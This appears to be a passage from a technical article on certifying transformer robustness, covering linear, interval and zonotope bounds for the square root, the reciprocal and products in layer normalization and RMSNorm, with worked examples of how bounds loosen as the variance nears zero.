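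The composed lower bound is the tangent to $g$ at $s=d$ if the root's tangent touches at $s=d$ and the reciprocal's touches at $v=\sqrt d$. The usual formulas don't ensure that these points match. With parallel tangents on [1, 4], the root's tangent touches where $v=1.5$ and the reciprocal's where $v\approx1.41$, and the composed line is less than 0.001 below the one-step tangent. On [0.01, 4], the points are $v=1.05$ and $v\approx0.45$, and the composed line is about 0.68 below the one-step tangent everywhere.

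The one-step rule is mostly a convenience on narrow ranges, but it meaningfully tightens the lower bound on wide ones. The upper bound is still loose when the range comes close to zero. For $s$ in [0.01, 4], the chord rises as much as 7.5 above $g$, and the only limit on the upper bound is $g(0)=1/\sqrt\delta$.

### Zonotope rules

A zonotope represents a curved function by a band: a line for the trend and a new generator for the error. For an input zonotope $x$ with range $[l,u]$, the output is

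$$y=\lambda x+\mu+\beta\,e_{\text{new}},$$

where $e_{\text{new}}$ is the new generator's scaling number. The upper and lower edges of the band have the same slope λ, whereas linear bounds may use two different slopes. The verifier finds the highest and lowest lines of slope λ that it needs to enclose the curve. The offset μ is the average of their intercepts and the error β is half their difference. For any convex or concave function, *PaRoT* (2020) takes the chord's slope for λ, which gives the band with the smallest area.

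Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced DeepT, a verifier for transformers that extends zonotopes to perturbations measured in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ distances. Its certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method, a result for the verifier as a whole. The library boundlab implements DeepT's rule for the reciprocal. For a tangent point $d$ the values are

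$$\lambda=-\frac1{d^2}, \qquad \mu=\frac{c_{\text{up}}+c_{\text{low}}}{2}, \qquad \beta=\frac{c_{\text{up}}-c_{\text{low}}}{2},$$

with intercepts

$$c_{\text{low}}=\frac2d, \qquad c_{\text{up}}=\max\left(\frac1l+\frac{l}{d^2},\;\frac1u+\frac{u}{d^2}\right).$$

The lower edge is the tangent at $d$. The upper edge goes through whichever endpoint of the curve sticks out farther above that slope.

The smallest band has $d=\sqrt{lu}$. On [1, 4] this is $d=2$, and the rule gives $\lambda=-1/4$, $\mu=9/8$ and $\beta=1/8$. If the input is $2.5+1.5e_1$, the output is

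$$y=0.5-0.375e_1+0.125e_{\text{new}},$$

with range [0, 1]. The true range is [0.25, 1].

The reciprocal of a positive number is positive, and later steps may depend on that, so the lower edge of the band should stay above zero. It is smallest at $x=u$, where it equals $(2d-u)/d^2$, which is positive exactly when $d>u/2$. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) derive this threshold in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* and take $d=\max(\sqrt{lu},\,u/2)$. At $d=u/2$ the minimum is exactly zero, so boundlab replaces $u/2$ in the max with $u/2+0.01$ to keep the minimum strictly positive. The midpoint tangent of Shi and colleagues doesn't need this correction, because $(l+u)/2$ exceeds $u/2$ whenever $l>0$.

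Keeping the lower bound on $1/x$ nonnegative makes the band between the linear bounds thicker. On $[0.01, 4]$, the thinnest band has its tangent point at $d=0.2$ and a maximum thickness of 90.25, but its lower edge falls to −90 at $x=4$. Moving the tangent point to $d=2$ raises that minimum to zero and increases the maximum thickness to about 99.

boundlab's fixed margin suits softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, because the divisor there is at least 1. It is less suitable for a normalization layer with a small divisor. Suppose the divisor lies in [0.01, 0.012]. The rule then sets $d=0.016$, outside the range. The band is still sound and positive, but it is about 14 thick, compared with 0.76 for $d=\sqrt{lu}$, which also satisfies the positivity condition. A margin proportional to $u$ would avoid this.

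The square root needs a band with the chord as its lower edge and the parallel tangent as its upper edge. The smallest-area construction gives

$$\lambda=\frac1{\sqrt l+\sqrt u}, \qquad \beta=\frac{(\sqrt u-\sqrt l)^2}{8(\sqrt l+\sqrt u)}, \qquad \mu=\frac{\sqrt{lu}}{\sqrt l+\sqrt u}+\beta.$$

On [1, 4] this is $y=x/3+17/24+e_{\text{new}}/24$. The band's lowest value is $\sqrt l$, so the output is positive whenever the input is, and the tangent point needs no adjustment. The band's highest value is 2.083, slightly more than the true maximum of 2.

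Chaining the square root and reciprocal rules on [1, 4] adds two generators and gives a band for $1/\sqrt x$ with a total thickness of 0.134. Applying the construction once to $x^{-1/2}$ adds one generator and gives a thickness of 0.127. The gain in precision is small here, but a transformer contains many normalizations, so halving the number of new generators also saves memory. The one-step band stays positive if its tangent point is above $u/3$, which is a weaker condition than the $u/2$ required for the reciprocal.

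### What current libraries implement

auto_LiRPA treats functions of one variable and operations on two variables, such as multiplication and division, as separate kinds of operation with their own linear relaxations, as Xu and colleagues describe. According to Zhou and colleagues, the standard version uses midpoint-style tangents for the root and the reciprocal, and it computes a quotient $x/y$ as $x$ times $1/y$. Their modified version switches to parallel tangents, can relax a quotient directly, and adds a rule for non-integer powers. That rule handles negative powers on positive ranges in one step, so it covers $(t+\delta)^{-1/2}$.

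It is hard to tell from their experiments how much the better relaxations help a neural network verifier. With improved relaxations, their solver solved 410 of 505 problems, up from 366, but that step combined several changes, and the problems came from general nonlinear optimization.

Users can add the one-step rule to the standard library. auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* explains how to define an operation that the library recognizes in a network's graph, call it from a PyTorch module and supply a class with its bounds. The network's code has to call this operation instead of the separate square root and reciprocal.

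TorchLean has interval and linear rules for all three functions. Its graph engine, documented in *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Graph.Engine*, defines the root as $\sqrt{\max(t,0)}$, so the root is still defined when the lower bound on the variance is negative. For operations without a linear rule, the engine uses constant bounds taken from the intervals.

The description in TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Operators.Arithmetic* swaps the lower and upper lines for the reciprocal. It correctly gives the chord as the lower bound for the square root, but it gives the same bound for the reciprocal, even though it calls that function convex. On [1, 4], this lower bound would be 3/4 at $t=2$, where the reciprocal is 1/2, so code that followed the description would be unsound.

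boundlab has less to offer for normalization. Its zonotope module imports rules for the ReLU, the exponential, the reciprocal and the hyperbolic tangent, but none for the square root, so the second half of the chain is ready and the first half is missing.

Any of these relaxations also gets tighter if the verifier splits the range. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) does this for general nonlinear functions. The verifier chooses a neuron and a point at which to split its range, then reuses the existing linear relaxations on each part. Splitting [1, 4] at 2 reduces the reciprocal's largest gap from 0.25 to 0.086 on the left part and 0.043 on the right. The verifier must compute bounds separately for each part, and the number of parts can double with every further neuron it splits.

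## Passing bounds through layer normalization and RMSNorm step by step

A verifier bounds layer normalization in a chain of short steps. For an input vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates, they are

$$c_i=x_i-\mu(x),\qquad t=\frac1n\sum_j c_j^2,\qquad D=\sqrt{t+\delta},\qquad w=\frac1D,\qquad y_i=\gamma_i\,c_i\,w+\beta_i.$$

Here $c$ is the centered vector, $t$ the variance, $D$ the divisor and $w$ its reciprocal. RMSNorm skips the centering, so its $t$ is the average of the $x_j^2$, and it also omits the bias.

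The table shows which steps are exact and which lose information.

| Step | Interval bounds | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and centering | exact for each coordinate if the verifier treats them as one linear map | exact |
| Squares | exact for each coordinate | chord and tangent |
| Average of the squares | too wide if the squares depend on one another | exact |
| Square root and reciprocal | exact for the given range of $t$ | chord and tangent |
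| Product $c_i\,w$ | too wide, because $w$ depends on $c_i$ | two planes |
| Gain γ and bias β | exact for each coordinate | exact |

### Layer normalization with interval bounds

The two-neuron example is too small for this chain because layer normalization maps any two different numbers to 1 and −1 (ignoring δ). We instead use four coordinates, $x=(3,-1,-2,0)$, and let each change by up to ε = 0.5. We set γ = 1 and β = 0, and omit δ because a value of $10^{-5}$ would not change any of the digits below.

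The mean of $x$ is 0, so centering leaves the vector unchanged at the center of the perturbation set. Elsewhere it mixes the coordinates:

$$c_1=\tfrac34x_1-\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac14x_3-\tfrac14x_4.$$

The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 1.5, so the radius is 0.5 · 1.5 = 0.75 and $c_1$ lies in [2.25, 3.75]. The other centered coordinates have the same radius.

| Coordinate | Range of $x_i$ | Range of $c_i$ | Range of $c_i^2$ |
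|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2.5, 3.5] | [2.25, 3.75] | [5.0625, 14.0625] |
| 2 | [−1.5, −0.5] | [−1.75, −0.25] | [0.0625, 3.0625] |
| 3 | [−2.5, −1.5] | [−2.75, −1.25] | [1.5625, 7.5625] |
| 4 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] | [0, 0.5625] |

The average of the last column is the variance, which lies in [1.672, 6.313], so the standard deviation lies in [1.293, 2.513] and its reciprocal $w$ in [0.398, 0.773]. Since $c_1$ and $w$ are both positive, multiplying their lower bounds and then their upper bounds gives an interval of about [0.90, 2.90] for the first output.

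A verifier that follows the formula literally gets looser bounds. It bounds the mean by [−0.5, 0.5], then subtracts that interval from [2.5, 3.5], which gives [2, 4] for $c_1$ instead of [2.25, 3.75]. The subtraction treats $x_1$ and the mean as unrelated, although the mean includes a quarter of $x_1$. The intervals for all four centered coordinates widen in this way, and the first output's interval grows to [0.73, 3.58]. Combining the mean and the subtraction into one matrix avoids this with almost no extra computation.

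TorchLean's interval rule for layer normalization bounds the mean separately. Its documentation calls the rule conservative and mentions an upper bound on the variance but no lower one. If the only lower bound on the divisor is $\sqrt\delta\approx0.00316$, the first output's upper bound in this example is $4/\sqrt\delta$, or about 1,265.

### Why the interval is too wide

The first output's true range is [1.387, 1.704], so the interval upper bound of 2.90 is too high. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a normalized coordinate never exceeds $\sqrt{n-1}$, so no input could push this output above √3 ≈ 1.732.

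One source of looseness is that the verifier bounds the squares as if the centered coordinates were independent. The lower bound on the variance, 1.672, requires every square to be at its minimum at once, which means $c=(2.25,-0.25,-1.25,0)$. No input produces this vector, because its entries sum to 0.75 and centered coordinates always sum to zero. The true range is [2.167, 5.25] for the variance and [1.472, 2.291] for the standard deviation.

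The other reason is that the verifier treats the numerator and the divisor as unrelated. It gets the bound of 2.90 by dividing 3.75, the largest $c_1$, by 1.293, a divisor that requires the smallest $c_1$. But a large $c_1$ makes the divisor large too. When $c_1=3.75$, its square alone contributes 14.06/4 = 3.52 to the variance, so the divisor is at least 1.875. The only input with $c_1=3.75$ is the corner $(3.5,-1.5,-2.5,-0.5)$, where the divisor is 2.278 and the output is 1.65.

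In this example, using the exact range of the standard deviation would lower the upper bound from 2.90 to 3.75/1.472 = 2.55. The remaining gap, from 2.55 to 1.704, is larger and arises because interval division treats the numerator and divisor as independent, although they vary together.

The variance can also be computed as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula equals the centered one for any single input, but the two can give quite different intervals. Here it puts the variance in [1.94, 5.25], which is tighter than the centered formula's [1.672, 6.313], because the mean stays close to zero. Adding 10 to every coordinate changes neither the outputs of layer normalization nor the centered formula's interval, but the mean of the squares now lies in [93.75, 113.75] and the square of the mean in [90.25, 110.25]. Their difference lies in [−16.5, 23.5], which is useless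 as a bound on a divisor. A verifier can compute both intervals and intersect them, but if it uses only one formula, it should use the centered one.

### RMSNorm with interval bounds

RMSNorm has no centering, so each square depends on one input coordinate only. In an $\ell_\infty$ ball the coordinates change independently, and all the squares really can reach their minimum at the same input. Adding up the squares of the ranges in the second column above gives

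$$q(x)\in\left[\frac{6.25+0.25+2.25+0}{4},\;\frac{12.25+2.25+6.25+0.25}{4}\right]=[2.1875,\;5.25].$$

This interval is exact. Deeper in a network it would be exact only for the box that the verifier has computed.

The divisor lies in [1.479, 2.291], so the first output lies in [2.5/2.291, 3.5/1.479], or about [1.09, 2.37]. The true range is [1.291, 1.823]. All the excess now comes from treating $x_1$ and the divisor as unrelated. For example, the upper bound of 2.37 uses $x_1=3.5$ in the numerator and $x_1=2.5$ in the divisor.

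A smaller ε does not cure this. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, compare the interval rule for RMSNorm with the function's derivative. Each step of their interval rule is exact by itself. For a very small ε, though, the composition overstates how strongly a coordinate affects its own output. With γ = 1 and δ ignored, the two sensitivities of $y_i$ to $x_i$ are

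$$\text{true: }\;\frac{1}{\sqrt q}\left(1-\frac{x_i^2}{nq}\right),\qquad\qquad \text{interval: }\;\frac{1}{\sqrt q}\left(1+\frac{x_i^2}{nq}\right).$$

Raising $x_1$ raises both the numerator and the divisor, and the two effects partly cancel. The interval rule adds them instead, hence the plus sign. In the example, $q=3.5$ and $x_1^2/(nq)=9/14$, so the true sensitivity of $y_1$ to $x_1$ is 0.19, while the interval rule gives 0.88. The effects of the other coordinates on $y_1$ are the same size in both calculations. When all the effects are added, the true output changes by at most about 0.53ε but the interval allows 1.22ε, so the interval is 2.3 times too wide however small ε gets.

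The mismatch is largest when the whole vector is scaled. If every coordinate grows by 1%, so does the divisor, and the output barely changes. The interval rule allows for a numerator that is 1% larger over a divisor that is 1% smaller, a change of about 2%. Xie and Alanwar state more generally that RMSNorm almost cancels a change along the direction of $x$, but the interval rule doesn't capture this cancellation.

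### Why verifiers multiply by the reciprocal

A verifier can divide intervals directly, because a quotient with a positive divisor reaches its extremes at the intervals' endpoints. Linear bounds on a quotient are harder, because the verifier must find a plane $\alpha x+\beta y+\gamma$ that stays below $x/y$ over a rectangle of values, and must check this with little computation.

A plane that is below the product $xy$ at all four corners of a rectangle is below it everywhere on the rectangle. Along each edge, $xy$ minus the plane is linear, so its smallest value on that edge is at a corner. Inside the rectangle, the difference is shaped like a saddle and has no lowest point.

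Checking only the corners is not enough to show that a plane bounds a quotient, because $x/y$ is curved along the edges where $x$ is fixed. Shi and colleagues give an example in which $x$ and $y$ both range over [0.05, 0.15] and the plane is $10x-20y+2$. They state that the gap, the quotient minus the plane, is smallest at (0.1, 0.1), which is not a corner. This is incorrect, because the gap is 0 at that point but −0.5 at the corner (0.05, 0.05), where the quotient is 1 and the plane is 1.5.

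A different plane on the same rectangle shows why checking only the corners is not enough. The plane $5x-5y+0.75$ is below the quotient by at least 0.08 at every corner, but on the edge $x=0.05$ it touches the quotient at $y=0.1$, where both equal 0.5. If the verifier raised the plane by 0.05, the plane would still be below the quotient at all four corners but above it at $(0.05, 0.1)$, so the bound would be unsound.

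Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by computing $x/y$ as $x$ times $1/y$. The reciprocal depends on one variable, so the chord and tangent from the previous section bound it, and simple planes bound the product. This method needs two relaxations instead of one.

### Planes for the product

Suppose $x$ lies in $[l_x,u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y,u_y]$. The differences $x-l_x$, $u_x-x$, $y-l_y$ and $u_y-y$ are never negative, so neither is the product of any two of them. Multiplying out $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$ gives the first line below, and the others follow in the same way:

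$$\begin{aligned}
xy&\;\ge\; l_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xl_y, & xy&\;\ge\; u_y\,x+u_x\,y-u_xu_y,\\
xy&\;\le\; u_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xu_y, & xy&\;\le\; l_y\,x+u_x\,y-u_xl_y.
\end{aligned}$$

Shi and colleagues proved that no plane has a smaller average gap to the product over the rectangle. The two planes in each row have the same average gap, a quarter of the rectangle's area. Their verifier always uses the planes on the left.

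In layer normalization $x$ is the centered coordinate $c_i$ and $y$ is the reciprocal $w$. The gain and bias follow as an affine step.

### What linear bounds keep

Linear bounds on $c_1$ and $w$ are functions of the same four inputs, so they rule out some combinations of a large numerator and a small divisor.

The midpoint tangents to the squares are

$$c_1^2\ge6c_1-9,\qquad c_2^2\ge-2c_2-1,\qquad c_3^2\ge-4c_3-4,\qquad c_4^2\ge0.$$

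Averaging them and substituting $c_i=x_i-\mu(x)$ gives

$$t\;\ge\;1.5x_1-0.5x_2-x_3-3.5.$$

The mean has dropped out, because the coefficients 1.5, −0.5 and −1 add up to zero. At the center this bound is 3.5, which is the true variance there, and its minimum over the perturbation set is 3.5 − 0.5 · 3 = 2. The interval chain gave only 1.672. The minimum of a linear function belongs to a single input, so the squares can no longer all take their smallest values at inputs that contradict each other. (The tangent for $c_2$ dips below zero near $c_2=-0.25$. The rule of Shi and colleagues for keeping squares nonnegative would move it, but the minimum would still be 2.)

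The chords give an upper bound with the same slopes, and its maximum is 5.56. The variance therefore lies in [2, 5.56]. Interval arithmetic gives [1.67, 6.31], and the true range is [2.17, 5.25].

Next comes the reciprocal of the root. Over this range of $t$, the chord of $1/\sqrt t$ falls from 0.707 to 0.424. It has a negative slope, so the verifier replaces $t$ by its lower bound and gets

$$w\;\le\;1.144-0.119x_1+0.040x_2+0.079x_3.$$

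The coefficient of $x_1$ is negative. Raising $x_1$ therefore raises the numerator but lowers the bound on the reciprocal, which is the relation that the interval chain threw away. With the left-hand plane for the product,

$$y_1=c_1w\;\le\;0.707\,c_1+2.25\,w-1.591,$$

and substituting the bounds on $c_1$ and $w$ gives a maximum of about 2.12. The same procedure with a midpoint tangent for $1/\sqrt t$ gives a lower bound of 1.30.

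The chord of the reciprocal and the plane for the product both add slack, so the bound of 2.12 is still well above the true maximum of 1.704. Its excess is about two thirds smaller than that of the interval bound.

The direction in which the verifier works also affects how tight the bounds are. Shi and colleagues explain why in an appendix, for a plain feed-forward network. If the verifier carries linear bounds forward, each layer multiplies the gap between the upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values of the weights. A backward pass multiplies the coefficients by the weights themselves, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Centering, like most linear layers, has weights of both signs.

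On small transformers that classify Yelp reviews, the average certified radius for changes to one word's vector in $\ell_2$ distance was 0.599 with forward bounds and 0.947 with backward bounds, but the backward bounds took 140 seconds instead of 12. Using forward bounds only inside attention gave 0.946 in 26 seconds. These models used layer normalization without the division, so the figures don't show how well either method bounds that step.

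### Tuning the planes

The two upper planes for the product have the same average gap, but a proof depends on the final bound and not on the average. In the example, the right-hand plane is

$$y_1\;\le\;0.424\,c_1+3.75\,w-1.590,$$

and it also gives a maximum of about 2.12. A weighted average of two sound upper bounds is sound as well. With a weight of 0.33 on the left-hand plane and 0.67 on the right-hand one, the maximum falls to 2.00.

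The mixture gives a tighter bound than either plane because, when the two bounds are written in terms of the inputs, their coefficients for $x_1$ and $x_2$ have opposite signs. For $x_1$, the coefficient is +0.262 in the left-hand bound and −0.129 in the right-hand bound. At a weight of 0.33, the coefficients of both inputs cancel, so uncertainty in $x_1$ and $x_2$ no longer loosens the bound.

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, make this weight a free parameter. For the upper bound, their family is

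$$xy\;\le\;\lambda\,(u_y\,x+l_x\,y-l_xu_y)+(1-\lambda)\,(l_y\,x+u_x\,y-u_xl_y),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

with a similar one for the lower bound. (They write it with a parameter α between −1 and 1, where $\lambda=(1-\alpha)/2$.) Every member has the same average gap. The verifier adjusts the weights of all products by gradient descent to improve whatever bound it is trying to prove. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* had described the same interpolation in 2024, as part of the verifier α,β-CROWN.

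For RMSNorm in the example, the upper bound is tightest, at 2.01, when all the weight is on the right-hand plane. The left-hand plane alone gives 2.11. For the lower bound, the left-hand plane is best in both layers.

| Bounds on the first output | Layer normalization | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.90, 2.90] | [1.09, 2.37] |
| Linear bounds, left-hand planes | [1.30, 2.12] | [1.29, 2.11] |
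| Linear bounds, tuned planes | [1.30, 2.00] | [1.29, 2.01] |
| True range | [1.39, 1.70] | [1.29, 1.82] |

Huang and colleagues also tried using tangent planes of quadratic surfaces as bounds. A bowl-shaped surface below the product gives the lower bounds, and an upside-down bowl above it gives the upper bounds. The quadratic surfaces have an average gap two thirds as large as the best plane's, but their tangent planes lose that advantage. The tangent plane at the middle of the rectangle is the same as the plane for λ = ½.

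They tested both families on the products inside attention, in sentiment classifiers with one to three layers. Interpolation gave the larger average certified radius in every setting. Its gain over the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues ranged from less than 1% to about 10%. The fixed planes still gave a larger radius on some sentences, even though interpolation reproduces them at λ = 1, because gradient descent does not always find the best weights. For a three-layer network, checking one radius took up to 100 seconds instead of 21.

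The inequalities hold for any product, so a verifier can also use them for $c_i\,w$, but we can't tell from these experiments how much a normalization layer would gain. All $n$ outputs of the layer share the reciprocal $w$, but each has its own product and so its own weights to tune.

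## What happens when the variance may be close to zero

The interval chain for layer normalization divides the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible divisor. For the vector $x=(3,-1,-2,0)$ with ε = 0.5, this gave an upper bound of 2.90 on the first output. The bound rises to 5.7 at ε = 1 and to about 1,900 at ε = 2.

Each centered coordinate has radius 1.5ε. At ε = 1, $c_1$ lies in [1.5, 4.5], and the smallest values of the four squares are 2.25, 0, 0.25 and 0. Their average is 0.625, so the bound is $4.5/\sqrt{0.625}\approx5.7$. At ε = 2, the centered coordinates lie in [0, 6], [−4, 2], [−5, 1] and [−3, 3]. All four ranges contain zero, so the lower bound on each square, and therefore on the variance, is zero. Only δ is left under the root, and with $\delta=10^{-5}$ the bound is $6/\sqrt\delta\approx1{,}897$.

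| ε | Variance, chain's lower bound | Variance, true minimum | First output, chain's upper bound | First output, true maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.90 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.17 | 5.7 | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 14 | 1.73 |
| 1.9 | 0.0056 | 0.18 | 78 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.125 | 1,897 | 1.73 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2,135 | 1.73 |

The true maximum stops at √3 ≈ 1.73, the largest value that any normalized coordinate can take when $n=4$.

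### How the variance bound collapses

A coordinate adds to the lower bound on the variance only if its range excludes zero. If the centered coordinates have interval centers $m_i$ and radii $r_i$, the bound is

$$\frac1n\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\;|m_i|-r_i\bigr)^2 .$$

As the radii grow, the small coordinates drop out of the sum first, and the large ones contribute less to it. Shi and colleagues give this as the reason layer normalization is hard to verify. When the perturbation is large, many ranges cross zero, which makes the lower bound on the standard deviation small and the upper bound on the output large.

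In a wide layer, a few large coordinates usually keep the sum above zero, but it can still become very small. Suppose the centers $m_i$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and all the radii are equal. The lower bound on the variance is about 0.15 for a radius of 1, 0.012 for a radius of 2, and 0.0004 for a radius of 3. The upper bound on the reciprocal of the divisor rises from 2.6 to 9.3 to 49.

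Linear bounds don't prevent the collapse. In the example at ε = 1, the midpoint tangents give a lower bound of 0.5 on the variance, which is worse than the interval bound of 0.625. At ε = 2, the rule that keeps the squares nonnegative replaces all four tangents with the zero line. The lower bound on the variance is then the constant 0, the upper bound on the reciprocal is the constant $1/\sqrt\delta$, and both planes for the product again give 1,897.

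When the lower bound on the variance is zero, the resulting bound depends almost entirely on δ, and without δ it would not be finite. The next table shows how much the bound changes with the value of δ and its place in the formula.

| δ | Largest reciprocal, δ under the root ($1/\sqrt\delta$) | Chain's bound on the first output at ε = 2 | Largest reciprocal, δ outside the root ($1/\delta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
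| $10^{-3}$ | 32 | 190 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ (PyTorch's default) | 316 | 1,897 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 10,000 | 60,000 | $10^8$ |
| $10^{-12}$ | 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 | $10^{12}$ |

A larger δ would give tighter bounds, but δ is part of the trained network, so the verifier can't increase it without changing the function.

### How steep the layers really are

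A bound of 1,900 on an output that never exceeds 1.73 is clearly an artifact of the bounding method. However, the function itself can be very steep where the variance is small, whichever verifier is used.

The usual measure of steepness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ such that two outputs never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between their inputs. It also gives a simple way to certify a network. If the correct class's score exceeds another's by $m$, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant $L$, then no perturbation shorter than $m/L$ can reduce that difference to zero.

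For a smooth function, the Lipschitz constant comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. The norm of the Jacobian is the largest factor by which the function stretches a very small change in its input. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) derives the Jacobian of layer normalization. With γ = 1, centered vector $c$ and divisor $D=\sqrt{\sigma^2+\delta}$, it is

$$J(x)=\frac1D\left(I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-\frac{c\,c^\top}{nD^2}\right).$$

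Adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the output. A change along $c$, which scales the centered vector, has almost no effect, because the last term of this matrix cancels all but a fraction $\delta/(\sigma^2+\delta)$ of it. The function multiplies a change perpendicular to both directions by $1/D$. Such a direction always exists with three or more coordinates, so the norm of the Jacobian is $1/D$. With two coordinates, no such direction exists unless $c=0$, which is why layer normalization was flat in the two-neuron example.

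The divisor is never smaller than $\sqrt\delta$, so the Lipschitz constant is at most $\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\delta$. With γ = 1, the function reaches this bound at every constant vector (one whose coordinates are all equal), because $c=0$ and $D=\sqrt\delta$ there. RMSNorm has the same bound, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hista and Numca* as a step in an argument about reinforcement learning for language models. RMSNorm is steepest at the zero vector and isn't especially steep at other constant vectors.

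The constant depends on how a paper writes the layer. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds δ to the sum of the squares instead of their average, so the same δ has $n$ times less effect. Its constant for both layers is $\sqrt n\,\max_i|\gamma_i|/\sqrt\delta$, which for a vector with 4,096 coordinates is 64 times larger than the constant with δ added to the average. Both constants are correct for their own formulas.

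A verifier can replace the global constant with a local one if it has a positive lower bound $v$ on the variance over the perturbation set. The function then stretches distances within the set by at most $1/\sqrt{v+\delta}$. In the example at ε = 0.5, $v=1.67$ and the factor is 0.77. The input moves by at most $\sqrt{4\cdot0.5^2}=1$ in straight-line distance, so the first output stays within 0.77 of its central value of 1.60. This gives [0.83, 2.38], whose upper bound is tighter than the 2.90 from the interval chain. At ε = 2 the factor is 316, and this method is as useless as the interval chain because it relies on the same variance bound.

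Trained networks do not usually operate near the steep region. *SpanNorm* (2026), which proposes a way of placing normalization in deep transformers, reports standard deviations measured during training in a 64-layer model with 5 billion parameters. Just before normalization, they were above 1 at every depth, and between about 1.10 and 1.33 at the layers sampled in the first half of the network. At those values the function slightly shrinks small changes. These measurements come from one architecture and ordinary training inputs, so they don't bound the variance over a perturbation set.

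*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) assumes that the input of every normalization layer stays a fixed distance from zero, but notes that δ makes this assumption unnecessary because it already guarantees a finite Lipschitz constant. Any finite constant is enough for some theorems, but a verifier needs a small one, so it has to prove that the variance stays well above zero.

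### Real zeros and false zeros

A variance bound of zero can mean that the perturbation set really contains a constant vector, or only that the bound is loose.

Near a constant vector, a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), every normalized coordinate is 0. Changing only the first coordinate to 0.49 makes the first output about −1.40, and changing it to 0.51 makes it about 1.40. A sound bound for perturbations of up to 0.01 must therefore include both values, which span most of the possible range from −1.73 to 1.73.

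The normalized outputs stay bounded even when the variance is close to zero. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that the squares of the normalized coordinates add up to $n\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\delta)$, which is never more than $n$, so the limit of $\sqrt{n-1}$ on each coordinate still holds when the formula includes $\delta$. A verifier that applies this limit would replace the bound of 1,897 with 1.73. At a constant vector, the bound can't be made much tighter than that, because the true range is nearly as wide.

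In the running example, the perturbation set contains a constant vector only once ε reaches 2.5, when $x_1$ can fall to 0.5 and $x_3$ can rise to 0.5. The interval lower bound on the variance is already zero at ε = 2. The smallest variance in the set at ε = 2 is 0.125, at (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), so the function stretches distances by a factor of at most 2.8 instead of 316. The interval bound is zero because it is computed as if all four centered coordinates could be zero together, which is impossible when $x_1$ is at least 1 and $x_3$ is at most 0.

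With the true minimum variance of 0.125, the interval chain would give an upper bound of $6/\sqrt{0.125}\approx17$ on the first output. This is still ten times too high, but about 110 times lower than 1,897. The verifier can compute the minimum variance over a box exactly, as the next section explains.

RMSNorm has no false zeros of this kind when its input set is a box. Its interval bound on the mean square is exact, so the lower bound is zero only if the box contains the zero vector. In the example, that happens at ε = 3. At ε = 2, $x_1$ is at least 1, so the mean square is at least 0.25 and the chain's upper bound is 5/0.5 = 10. False zeros can still occur deeper in a network, where the box may contain the zero vector even though no input in the perturbation set produces it.

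The documentation of LeanCert, which includes verified interval arithmetic for transformer components, shows how easily the two cases get mixed up. It warns that if $x$ lies in [0.9, 1.1], then so does its mean, and subtracting the two intervals gives [−0.2, 0.2] instead of [0, 0]. But the exact answer is [0, 0] only if all the coordinates are always equal. If four coordinates vary independently in [0.9, 1.1], each centered coordinate ranges over [−0.15, 0.15]. This box contains the point (1, 1, 1, 1), which has zero variance, so even exact arithmetic can't give a positive lower bound on the variance.

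### Why depth compounds the problem

Suppose a network applies layer normalization twice in a row, with γ = 1 and β = 0. The second application changes almost nothing, because the first has already produced a vector with mean 0 and a variance very close to 1 (unless the original variance is comparable to δ). The interval chain doesn't keep track of this. At ε = 2 in the example, it gives the second layer these four ranges:

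$$[0,\,1897],\qquad[-1265,\,632],\qquad[-1581,\,316],\qquad[-949,\,949].$$

After centering, all four ranges contain zero, so the lower bound on the variance is again zero. The largest numerator is now about 2,372, and dividing it by $\sqrt\delta$ gives an upper bound of 750,000 on the first output. A third application raises the bound to about 300 million, while the true maximum is still 1.73.

The same thing can happen in a real network, which has weights, activation functions and attention between the normalizations. One loose layer produces wide intervals, and wide intervals are likely to cross zero at the next normalization. The problem can therefore start even when the perturbation leaves the true variance far from zero at every layer. Applying the limit of $\sqrt{n-1}$ stops the bounds from growing this way, but if every coordinate's interval becomes $[-\sqrt{n-1},\sqrt{n-1}]$, the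 bounds no longer contain any information about the input.

Lipschitz constants compound as well, because the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their constants. Than uses this to explain why normalization helps networks generalize. When the variance is large, each normalization layer reduces the network's sensitivity, and the reduction grows exponentially with the number of these layers. If the standard deviation is 1.2 at each of five layers, the normalizations contribute a combined factor of about 0.4. But a verifier with no useful variance bounds has to use 316 for each layer, which gives a product of about 3 trillion. Than's argument assumes large variances, which a verifier can't establish when its intervals are too wide.

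### What the division costs in trained transformers

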